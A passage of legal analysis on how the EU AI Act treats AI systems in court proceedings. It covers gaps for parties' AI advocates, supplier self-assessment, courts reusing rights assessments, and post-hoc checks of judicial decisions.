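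Point 8(a) doesn't cover a partisan AI advocate, because parties and their lawyers don't act for the court. The insurer in a damp case could use an untested system to write its arguments, while the court's neutral system would need documentation, logs and a rights assessment. Other rules fill only a small part of this gap. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required professional users to disclose deepfakes, and Italy's law lets lawyers use AI only to support their own work and requires them to tell their clients about it.

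Treating the two differently makes sense because an opponent can attack the insurer's arguments but may hesitate to attack the court's own expert. However, the extra cost could push courts to leave AI to the parties, which would favour whichever side can afford the better system. A court could reduce this imbalance by setting its own rules on how much weight to give a party's AI output.

The AI Act only partly addresses the situation where one supplier serves many courts. The supplier must monitor its system after selling it, report serious incidents, correct faults and warn the courts that use it. But it checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. Each court assesses how the system affects fundamental rights, but it may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar use, so fifty courts could rely on the same mistaken assessment.

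The Act doesn't limit how many courts may depend on one product, and it doesn't require courts to compare their errors or reopen old cases when a fault is found. The authority that supervises AI products may not interfere with judges' work, which protects their independence but also prevents the authority from correcting past judgments. A national court service would have to write these duties into its own rules and contracts. It could probably do some of the checking with software that looks for unusual patterns in finished decisions, since the European Commission would generally exempt such a tool as long as it doesn't profile judges or propose outcomes in live cases.
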